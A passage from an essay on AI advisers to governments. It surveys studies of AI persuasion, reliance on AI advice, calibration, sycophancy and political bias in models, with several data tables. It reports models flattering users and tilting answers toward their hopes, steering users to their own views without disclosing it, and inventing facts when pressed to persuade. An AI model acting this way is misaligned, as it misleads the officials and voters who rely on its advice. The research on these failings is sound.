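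In one experiment, councillors saw how many parents were satisfied with two fictitious schools. One school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, and the other had 47 and 9. The second school had fewer satisfied parents but a higher share of them, 84% against 77%. When the schools were called only A and B, about three-quarters of councillors correctly chose the second, and their politics made no significant difference.

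Other councillors saw the same numbers with one school labelled public and the other private. In these groups and a parallel experiment on road maintenance, 84–98% answered correctly when the numbers fitted their views, but only 38–61% did when the numbers conflicted most with them. Ordinary Danes showed a broadly similar bias. So people can misread a simple table if they dislike what it shows, even on a less divisive subject such as road maintenance.

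More evidence did not reduce the influence of councillors' own views. In a third experiment, councillors compared two providers of medical rehabilitation using one, three or five rows of figures that all favoured the same provider. When the private provider did better, councillors' views influenced their answers more with five rows than with one. When the public provider did better, the number of rows made no clear difference.

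The councillors faced no consequences for a wrong answer, and they might take more care over a real contract. They would also have staff to work out the percentages. But in a real debate they could resist an unwelcome figure in other ways, such as questioning the survey or saying that something else matters more.

### Why tariffs are different from reminder letters

These studies suggest that evidence changes policy most readily when the change is cheap, one office can make it and few people lose from it. A reminder letter, for example, bothers mainly people who haven't paid their taxes. This conclusion rests on comparing different officials and policies, because no experiment here varied political conflict while keeping everything else the same. The American cities had dealt with political objections before each trial began, so their low rate of adoption shows how much evidence can go unused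 even without a political fight.

Decisions about tariffs and monetary systems differ from these cases. A Brazilian mayor can have a letter sent, but the tariff of 1930 needed a majority in Congress, where many members wanted to protect producers. Better evidence would not remove a finance minister's temptation to create surprise inflation. A government could not test leaving the gold standard in half the country first. Leaving also meant adopting a new goal, while a city that rewords a letter keeps its goal of collecting taxes.

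Inertia may matter less for major policies, however. City staff said that successful nudges were not adopted because leaders did not give them enough attention. A currency crisis gets a prime minister's attention immediately, so a government that has ignored a more effective letter for years may adopt a large reform within days.

### Which delays AI could remove

The American results suggest that an AI adviser would help more by reducing the work of adopting a policy than by strengthening the evidence for it. Suppose a new yearly letter would bring a city $50,000 if it works, and officials think it has an 80% chance of working. The expected gain is $40,000, but setting up the letter would take $60,000 of staff time, so they don't send it. Proof that the letter works would raise the expected gain to $50,000, which is still less than the cost. If AI did most of the work and cut the cost to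 $20,000, sending the letter would be worthwhile even with the original evidence.

AI could also shorten the search for evidence. Hjort and colleagues wondered why mayors who valued research had not already found it. An AI adviser could find the trials and draft a letter for any of Brazil's 5,570 municipalities in minutes. But it would help only the mayors who consulted it, and most of the invited mayors skipped a free session on raising more tax.

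An AI adviser could plausibly also explain study results to officials. It could apply the rule for combining old and new estimates, and state how many people a study covered as well as its margin of error. In a follow-up with online workers, Vivalt and Coville found that participants responded more sensibly to differences in precision when they saw sample sizes.

Getting evidence to officials at the right time is harder. Cities adopted fewer nudges when the staff who had worked on the trial had left, though this difference could be due to chance. An AI system could keep the results and bring them up when a department next revises its letters. A reminder alone would probably achieve little, since city staff ranked reminders among the least helpful measures.

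The most promising use of AI is fitting new advice into existing procedures. AI could search a city's regular mailings for one that could carry the tested wording, so nobody had to create a new one. The result might still be well below the 67% rate, because that rate may partly reflect how much managers cared about the messages their departments already sent.

AI could not remove delays caused by what leaders want. If the letter in the example also angered a group whose support the mayor valued at $100,000, neither better evidence nor cheaper staff work would get it sent. An AI adviser could prevent honest arithmetic mistakes by working out the two schools' percentages for a Danish councillor, but it could not make him want the private school to be better, or give a minister the votes to cut a tariff.

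For major reforms, faster preparation would matter mainly when leaders are already willing to act. A year before its 1991 reforms, India had a plan to replace import licences, but the government shelved it.

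## Do people believe AI advice, and should they?

An AI adviser could have drafted a plan like India's in an afternoon, but ministers would still have had to believe it. Recent experiments show that AI can change people's minds in conversation, including about economics. They provide less evidence on whether people follow AI's recommendations when making decisions, and very little on how politicians respond.

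### Changing minds in conversation

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Each participant then chatted with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. After the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average, participants gave their ratings again.

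The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points towards its position, compared with a control group. In an earlier experiment, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them about 9. A month later, 36–42% of the conversation's effect remained.

People are harder to persuade about presidential candidates. Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one side or the other before elections in three countries. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that roughly a third of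 the American effect lasted a month.

Much of the models' persuasiveness came from factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were 27% more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence than when told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the listener added less than half a point. But telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, suspects that a model pressed for more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts inventing others. The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people, because a model told to invent evidence was no more persuasive.

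AI is now more persuasive than highly skilled people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on British policy questions. The elite debaters in the study had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

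| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Coached debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their own past conversations. They matched it only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them.

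Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Rent control, trade deficits and ChatGPT

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested AI persuasion on economic questions in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They asked Americans about six beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists, such as that rent control improves affordable housing and that tax cuts pay for themselves. Of the 2,414 people they first surveyed, 93% held at least one of these beliefs.

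In the main experiment, 2,144 people each discussed one of their own beliefs with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence. After three exchanges, 34% of those who had seen no warning about bias had abandoned the belief.

This looks much more effective than telling people what economists think, which moved opinion by only a few points when Sapienza and Zingales tried it. ChatGPT could give reasons and answer objections. But everyone in the experiment talked to ChatGPT, so we can't tell how many would have changed their answers anyway when asked again. The experiment also measured beliefs only straight after the conversation.

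Moving people towards the consensus doesn't always make them better informed. One of the six beliefs was that when a country buys more from abroad than it sells, "factories here shrink and jobs leave". Economists have good objections to this as a general claim about trade deficits. But Chinese imports did close American factories, and most economists underestimated the harm to the workers, so an AI that persuaded people in a furniture town not to worry about this in 2000 would have misled them.

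Some participants saw a warning before their conversation. A neutral warning about AI bias made no clear difference. The strongest warning told people that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. It reduced the average change in belief by 28%, and only 22% of those who saw it abandoned the belief. They still engaged with ChatGPT, and wrote and argued more than people who had seen no warning.

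Among people who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. The partisan warnings worked on both groups, with no clear difference between Republicans and Democrats. Most of the people who saw no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, but this could change as politicians in both parties accuse AI of bias.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning can work without being partisan. But people who become warier of AI in general may resist its good advice as well as its bad advice.

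An ordinary chatbot may also be much less persuasive than the ones in these experiments, which were instructed to persuade. Eric So, Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross of MIT built a chatbot to challenge people's mistaken beliefs about money. Zaino reports in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* that it produced a lasting change. An off-the-shelf chatbot had little more effect than asking people to stop and reconsider.

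### Following a recommendation

Someone can agree with an AI at the end of a chat without having to act on its advice. Relying on the advice means changing a decision, so researchers study reliance separately from agreement.

Early experiments on advice from algorithms seemed to conflict. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than a human forecaster. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. But professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than other people did, which made them less accurate. The same could happen in governments, where the people receiving advice are often experienced professionals.

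Later work suggests that how much people rely on algorithms depends on the situation. In 2018, for example, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answers slightly.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) compares sources of advice in an experiment where 69 people in a university course played city managers. In each round they made a forecast, such as how many applications a grant programme would get, then saw a recommendation and could revise their forecast. The researchers fixed the recommendations in advance and labelled each one as coming from the city's own "enterprise AI", an outside "personal AI" or a human expert.

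They measured reliance as the weight people gave to the advice, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. Someone who first forecasts 400 applications, sees a recommendation of 600 and settles on 530 has given it a weight of 0.65.

| Label on the advice | Weight with all rounds pooled (95% interval) | Weight averaged across participants |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42–0.79) | 0.38 |
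| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36–0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37–0.71) | 0.44 |

Enterprise AI ranks first on one measure and last on the other. The pooled measure counts rounds more heavily when the advice was far from the participant's first forecast. The intervals also overlap widely, and each label came with different forecasting tasks. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether people rely more on AI or on human experts.

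The study does show that people often don't ask for advice. In ten rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's recommendation. Even when the code had only four characters, they tried to enter it in 54% of rounds. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained the advice.

People may consult an AI even if they think a human would know more. In research by So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang, participants consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI ones, Zaino reports. But people dislike admitting an embarrassing mistake to someone who might judge them, and So told MIT Sloan that this makes them more likely to take such problems to an AI. A finance minister who doesn't understand the bond market might also ask an AI questions she would be ashamed to ask her officials. In public she might avoid relying on AI, because someone who always defers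 to a machine can look unnecessary.

AI may have another advantage over human experts. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don’t*, found that people see experts who keep giving the same advice as biased and those who change it as poorly informed, so they distrust both. People were much more willing to follow the advice when it came from an algorithm. This advantage may not last if people come to see AI as politically biased, as some of DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants did.

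### Confidence and guessing

People can't judge an AI's accuracy by how honest it seems. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether listeners thought it had made things up. Listeners were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot from false claims as from true ones.

An adviser would be easier to use if it were well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched how often it was right. If a well-calibrated AI makes 100 forecasts, each with 80% confidence, about 80 should come true. If only 60 do, the AI is overconfident, and a minister who trusts the 80% figure will accept too much risk.

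Good calibration isn't enough to make an adviser useful. If unemployment rises in half of all months, a forecaster who gives it a 50% chance every month is perfectly calibrated but tells nobody anything. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, rewards both calibration and useful information. It is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For events that happen 80% of the time, a forecaster who always gives 80% scores 0.16 on average. One who always gives 95% scores 0.18, and one who always gives 50% scores 0.25.

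Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a test of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the test measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

A model that knows more can still be riskier to rely on. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 15 and declines to answer the other 15. About 82% of its answers are right. A second model answers 50 correctly, guesses wrongly on 2 and declines to answer 48, so about 96% of its answers are right. A minister who can't check the answers may be better off with the second model, even though it leaves many more questions unanswered.

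A test like this uses questions with known answers, so it can't show whether a model would recognize the limits of its knowledge when asked what a new tariff would do.

### Earning a track record

People learn whom to trust partly by seeing who turns out to be right. This is hard with economic advice because the results can take years to appear, even for a household. Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice* gives the example of a retiree who asks a chatbot when to start claiming her pension. The chatbot answers confidently but may have overlooked that her spouse is younger and in poor health, which could change the answer. She may not discover the mistake until long after she has acted on it.

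Governments have a harder problem because they can't see what would have happened under another policy. If a country cuts tariffs and grows faster, the cause may be a rise in the price of its exports. Advisers can also lose their audience before events prove them right, as Gustav Cassel did in the 1920s.

Major decisions are also too rare to build a track record quickly. Suppose experts are right on 60% of questions and an AI is right on 70%. With 100 separate questions, chance typically moves a score by about 5 points, so a 10-point lead would be fairly convincing. With 10 questions, chance typically moves it by about 15 points, so the same lead would mean little. A government that makes one major economic decision a year would need a century to see the results of 100 decisions.

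Smaller questions can provide evidence sooner. An AI could publish monthly forecasts of inflation, employment and tariff revenue for dozens of countries, and an independent body could score them against forecasts by human economists. This would show whether the AI's confidence is justified. But an AI could forecast next month's inflation well without knowing what would happen if the central bank changed its policy.

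Predicting the results of policy experiments would be a better test of that knowledge. For example, before each of the 73 trials that American cities ran on their letters and emails, an AI could have estimated how much the new wording would raise the response, and the city would have learned the answer within months. The trials would have to be new, because a model may have read the results of old ones. Larger reforms allow a weaker test, in which an AI predicts how results will differ between countries that adopt a policy and countries that don't.

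Checking whether an AI agrees with a panel of leading economists is even quicker. But this measures agreement with the consensus, so a model that had learned the profession's mistakes would score well.

For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked a representative sample of adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing. They gave the requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then simulated lifetimes of following the answers, including job losses and stock market slumps. The models advised people to spend less while working and build up savings for hard times, according to Stanford's business school. MIT Sloan reports that the advice was better when the researchers phrased the questions as an economist would, so its quality depends partly on what people know to ask.

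A simulation avoids the wait for results, but it can only be as good as its model of the economy. Economists know a fair amount about the risks a household faces, but they agree much less about how a whole economy would respond to a large reform.

Officials can now reasonably rely on AI for work they can check, such as finding studies or calculating the cost of a tax cut under stated assumptions. They have much less reason to accept its judgment on an untried reform just because it argues well. A long public record of forecasts scored against outcomes would give them more reason to trust it, especially if the record included predictions of policies' effects.

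### From private belief to policy

Even when an AI persuades people of something true, policy may not change. A campaign first has to get people to talk to the AI, which Rand calls a high bar. Suppose a fifth of voters discuss a carbon tax with an AI that moves them by 12.9 points. Average support across all voters rises by 2.6 points, but if the effect fades as it did in the 2026 experiments, only 0.4 points remain several months later. According to a study described in PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, traditional campaign methods are currently better at reaching people on a large scale. Opponents of the tax can also use persuasive AI.

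Timing could make a small effect matter more. Conversations with AI the day before a close referendum could change the result, and the new law would remain after voters' opinions had drifted back. AI could also help a government keep a policy going until people can see its benefits, as Stockholm's residents did with the congestion charge.

But changing voters' minds helps only when their disbelief is blocking a policy. A better explanation of tariffs, for example, would not have given Senator Smoot a reason to stop protecting Utah's sugar beet farmers.

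A minister who follows an AI's advice may have to defend her use of AI as well as the policy. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who saw the strongest warning were less willing to let politicians use AI to gather information about policy.

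## Whose interests would an AI adviser serve?

Economic theory supports the worry about politicians using a biased AI. Advice is worth less when the adviser and the decision-maker want different things, even if the adviser never tells an outright lie.

### How much a biased adviser can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much is lost. Suppose a finance minister must choose the size of a stimulus on a scale from 0 to 1, and the right size is equally likely to be anywhere on it. Only her adviser knows the right size, but she knows that he always wants her to choose 0.1 more than that.

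If she believed whatever number he gave, he would add 0.1. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, he would add 0.2, so she can't trust any exact number. But he can credibly tell her whether the right size is above or below 0.3. Her best choice is then the middle of the range he names, which is 0.15 if he says "below" and 0.65 if he says "above". When the right size is exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. When the right size is lower, he prefers 0.15, and when it is higher, he prefers 0.65, so he has no reason to lie.

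For a bias of *b*, the split between the two messages comes at 1/2 − 2*b*. It reaches zero when *b* is 0.25, and at that bias or higher, the adviser can't tell her anything she would believe. With a bias of only 0.01, he could use up to seven different messages. In the example, the two messages reduce her average squared error to 37% of what it would be without advice, so a biased adviser can still be very useful.

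A minister with an AI adviser may do better than this, because she can ask for its calculations and have someone check them. But she may also do worse, because someone who buys an AI system often doesn't know which way it is biased, while the minister in the example knows exactly how her adviser is biased.

### An adviser that tries to please

An AI can bias its advice in a different direction for each user, unlike the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model, whose bias is the same for everyone. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that knows more than the user and aims both to be accurate and to make the user feel well off. This AI therefore biases its answers towards what the user would like to believe.

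This does harm even if the user sees through it. Suppose a minister asks an AI whether a tariff will create jobs. She hopes it will, but it is equally likely that it won't. An accurate AI would tell her which is true. An AI that tries to please her would say yes whenever the tariff would create jobs, and also half the time when it wouldn't. If she knows this, she treats a yes as a two-thirds chance that the tariff will create jobs, so she remains unsure when an accurate AI would have settled the question. If she doesn't know it, she believes every yes, and a third of them are wrong.

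Egorov and Sonin find that better-informed users get more informative and less tilted advice. If they are right, a government that replaced its economists with AI might get worse answers from the AI. They also find that the tilt matters most when people's hopes and beliefs differ. This is plausible, since a protectionist who already expects tariffs to create jobs needs no encouragement, but one who doubts it would like to be told that tariffs do create jobs.

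Researchers can't change what a tariff really does to see whether an AI's answers follow the truth. Egorov and Sonin's solution is to ask the same question many times while separately varying what the user claims to want and to believe already. In their model, the shifts in the answers show how strongly the AI responds to the facts. The method works only if the model correctly describes what the AI is trading off. The test is easy to run on an AI, but nobody could run it on a human adviser, who would remember the previous question.

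### How far to follow an adviser who may be misaligned

Sometimes a minister doesn't know whether her adviser is biased. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, ask what she should do if the adviser is honest with a known probability but could otherwise say anything. As a precaution, they assume that a dishonest adviser does as much damage as possible. They are not predicting that AI will be hostile.

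Their answer is a "trust region", a range of reported beliefs that the minister should accept at face value. She should treat a more extreme report as if it were at the nearest edge of the range. Suppose a bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent, the adviser knows which, and he is honest with probability 80%. If the minister's losses grow with the square of her error, her trust region runs from 20% to 80%. When he tells her the bank is certainly insolvent, she should act as if the chance were 80%. If his probability of being honest is 60%, the region shrinks to 40–60%, and if it is 50% or less, she should ignore him. On questions with many possible answers, advice can be worth having even when the adviser is probably dishonest.

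The drawback of this caution is that good advice is sometimes extreme. An adviser who told a finance minister in 1930 that leaving the gold standard would almost certainly help would have been right, but a minister following the rule would have discounted the advice. She would also need to know how likely the adviser is to be honest, and nobody can measure that well for an AI system. A system with a good record of forecasting monthly inflation could still be biased on questions that matter more to the company behind it.

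### Do current models tell people what they want to hear?

Sycophancy, the tendency to say what the listener wants to hear, is common in AI models. Cheng and Jurafsky (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes research in which participants rated sycophantic answers as better and more trustworthy.

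The effect on decisions is less alarming. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people tasks such as dividing up investments or deciding how far to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. But among those who chatted, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than among those who didn't. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected AI to push people further apart.

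People seem to have allowed for the flattery and used the information. When the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, it brought people together less and users found it less useful. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and saw no trend towards more sycophancy over time. This is good news for ordinary users, but an AI can improve decisions and still be less informative than an honest one. The participants also didn't have to please a party or win an election, as politicians do.

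Political questions give more cause for concern. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026), researchers at AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, asked a model to help two German politicians prepare for a hearing on AI regulation. The model's answer was that the evidence favoured strong regulation when the request was presented as coming from a centre-left politician's office, and caution when the office was centre-right. Its stated confidence was medium both times. Each email also described that side's worries, so the names alone may not have caused the difference. The tests were small, and in other cases such changes made no difference.

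A Princeton audit found a much smaller effect among real users. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions just before the midterm elections, with and without memory of past chats. Preliminary results show that memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.1 standard deviations. *AI Pandering*, which used simulated users, found the strongest effects for those with extreme views.

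### What the models themselves favour

An AI that doesn't flatter its user may push a view of its own instead. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) made six models pick a side on 220 contested questions. They then posed as users who leaned one way or the other and asked for help with the same questions. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models mostly followed the user's lean. Grok 4.6 moved towards the side it had picked. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. Two ministers with identical views could therefore get quite different advice if their governments had bought different models.

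Few of the models were open about this. Of the replies that argued against the user's position, 85% did not mention that the model had a view of its own. Even when a model almost always followed the user, the researchers could detect which side it favored from its internal activity with 88% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 53%.

On economic policy, Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, measured what an older model, GPT-4o mini, gave most weight to. He asked it to play a minister or central banker and score a proposal from 0 to 100, and varied seven projected effects. Across 64,000 answers, the average score changed like this:

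| Projected effect | All five policy areas | Monetary policy only |
|---|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | −15.9 | −17.5 |
| More environmental harm | −14.5 | −15.9 |
| More inequality | −14.3 | −14.0 |
| Greater risk of bank stress | −12.7 | −18.1 |
| Higher public debt | −9.0 | −9.6 |
| Higher inflation | −7.1 | −12.9 |
| Faster growth | +2.9 | −0.5 |

Chupilkin concludes that the model leans left. Four other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also reacted most to unemployment when he tested them on a fiscal stimulus. But these weights depend on the size of the changes he chose. He compared inflation of 5% with 2%, and a gain in growth of 2 points with a gain of half a point. Growth improved either way, which may partly explain its low score.

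The weight an AI adviser gives to each goal still matters. Kenneth Rogoff wanted a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, but a bank that took its advice from a model like this might get advice that gives inflation less weight than society does. A minister who asks an AI whether to adopt a plan, rather than what the plan would do, gets the AI's value judgments along with its forecasts.

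Outsiders can also influence the advice. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026), the Japanese voting study mentioned earlier, used 36,300 invented voter profiles. Changing a voter's policy views moved the recommendations by 50–98 percentage points, while changing gender or region moved them by at most 7, which is how a voting adviser should behave. But models from three companies sent left-leaning voters to the Communists even though other parties took the same positions on those issues. When a profile included no policy views, the models did not consistently lean left.

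Miyazaki and Hall blame the models' sources, because the big national papers block AI systems and the models often mistook the party's own pages for independent news. They did not test what would happen if the papers allowed access, so this explanation is likely but unproven. In Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall expects parties to start writing deliberately for AI. Industry lobbies could do the same. Sugar producers, for example, have good reason to publish hundreds of readable pages on the benefits of a sugar tariff, which individual consumers have little reason to rebut.

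### Who controls the adviser?

A company can quickly change how its model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that relying more on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. The next month Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions.

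People noticed both changes because they were crude. They would be much less likely to notice a slight bias on, say, financial regulation. It is uncertain how much such a bias would sway the public. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment that found little effect. But a company that wanted a favourable rule would need to influence only a few officials.

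Governments can set conditions when they buy AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models agencies buy. His budget director told agencies in December to apply them (Vought 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and put accuracy and objectivity first. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them (GovCIO Media, *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*). Companies that want federal contracts must measure and disclose political bias (Washington Examiner, *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*).

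The government has since been writing AI rules into its contracts. In August 2026, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the draft's "unbiased AI principles" among the complaints. The GSA issued the clause around the start of October without waiting for formal rulemaking. It took effect on October 19 with some changes industry had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Later that month, the Pentagon sent its buyers guidance on the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

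Few people would object to the wording of the two principles, but the government that judges whether a model is truthful also has policies to defend. Most economists would say that American buyers pay much of the cost of a tariff, and an administration that denies this could call a model biased for repeating it. A company with a large federal contract might then soften its model's answer without being ordered to.

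The required measurements may also miss the problem. The usual test for political bias checks whether a model argues each side of an issue equally well. All six models that Pradhan and colleagues studied passed that kind of test, including the ones that steered users when giving advice.

### Choosing an adviser who agrees

Leaders who want a favourable answer can pick another model instead of changing the one they have. Suppose each of five models has an independent 20% chance of endorsing a harmful plan. A minister who asks all five and mentions only the most favourable answer will have an endorsement 67% of the time, compared with 20% for a minister who asks only one, even if every model answers honestly.

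Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) shows how flattery can arise even when a boss wants the truth. A boss who can't check a subordinate's work directly may judge it against her own impression, so the subordinate learns to report what the boss already thinks. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI company whose users judge accuracy by whether answers agree with their own views.

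An AI system has no career to protect, so it lacks the usual motive for flattering a boss. But the company that trains it needs to keep its customers, which may give it a reason to make the system flatter them. A minister can also switch chatbots in seconds without anyone knowing, whereas replacing a human adviser takes time and attracts attention, as it did when Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Still, flattery is easier to detect and fix in AI than in people, provided that someone outside the minister's office is checking for it. Researchers can ask an AI the same question a thousand times under different ministers' names, and developers can correct any flattery the tests reveal.

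People can also ignore an honest AI's warning. After the tariff announcement of April 2025, observers noticed that several chatbots, when asked how to fix trade deficits, suggested much the same formula that officials had used. Marsh accepts that nobody can prove officials got the formula from a chatbot. If they did, they ignored the chatbots' warnings that it was simplistic and risky.

### What could keep the advice honest

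The law could require AI advisers to serve the user's long-term interest, as it requires of trustees. This would suit a household saving for retirement. But a minister's long-term interest may be to win the next election, and people disagree about what the public interest is. A narrower duty would be easier to enforce. Hall suggests that a voting adviser should accept the user's values as stated, check factual claims independently, and say which disagreements are about facts and which are about values. An adviser to a minister could follow the same principles. If she cares more about laid-off workers than about cheaper goods, the AI should accept that priority, but it should still tell her if a tariff won't bring the jobs back.

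Public tests could show whether a model keeps to such a duty. They should test the advice a model gives, not just its ability to argue both sides, and they should vary who is asking and what that person hopes to hear. Testers would have to keep some questions secret so that companies couldn't train for them, and repeat the tests after every update. Human economists also have conflicts of interest, but they don't face anything as strict.

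Asking several models is less of a safeguard than it seems, because they may share the same bias. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan show that consulting a second biased expert helps only if the two are biased in opposite directions. In Japan, models from competing companies made the same mistake, and Chupilkin's models had similar priorities. A minister would learn more from a model instructed to argue against the plan, or from an economist who dislikes it.

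Publishing the advice would be the most effective check on leaders who look for advisers who agree with them. Australia's reports on the cost of tariffs gave farmers and miners figures to campaign with, even while ministers rejected the advice. A government could likewise publish the question it asked an AI adviser, the model's name and version, and the full answer. An independent body would have to choose the model in advance, because otherwise ministers could publish only the answers they liked.

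Current transparency laws don't achieve this. A British technology secretary had to release a few of his ChatGPT questions after a magazine requested them, but the government rejected broader requests as "vexatious". Germany's digital minister told a newspaper that he often uses AI chatbots for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

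Publishing every exchange with an AI adviser would go too far, because ministers would stop asking the basic questions they are embarrassed to put to their officials. A reasonable compromise is to keep informal questions private and publish the formal recommendation on each major decision. Ministers could still look for a chatbot that agreed with them, but they would have to explain in public why they had rejected the formal recommendation.
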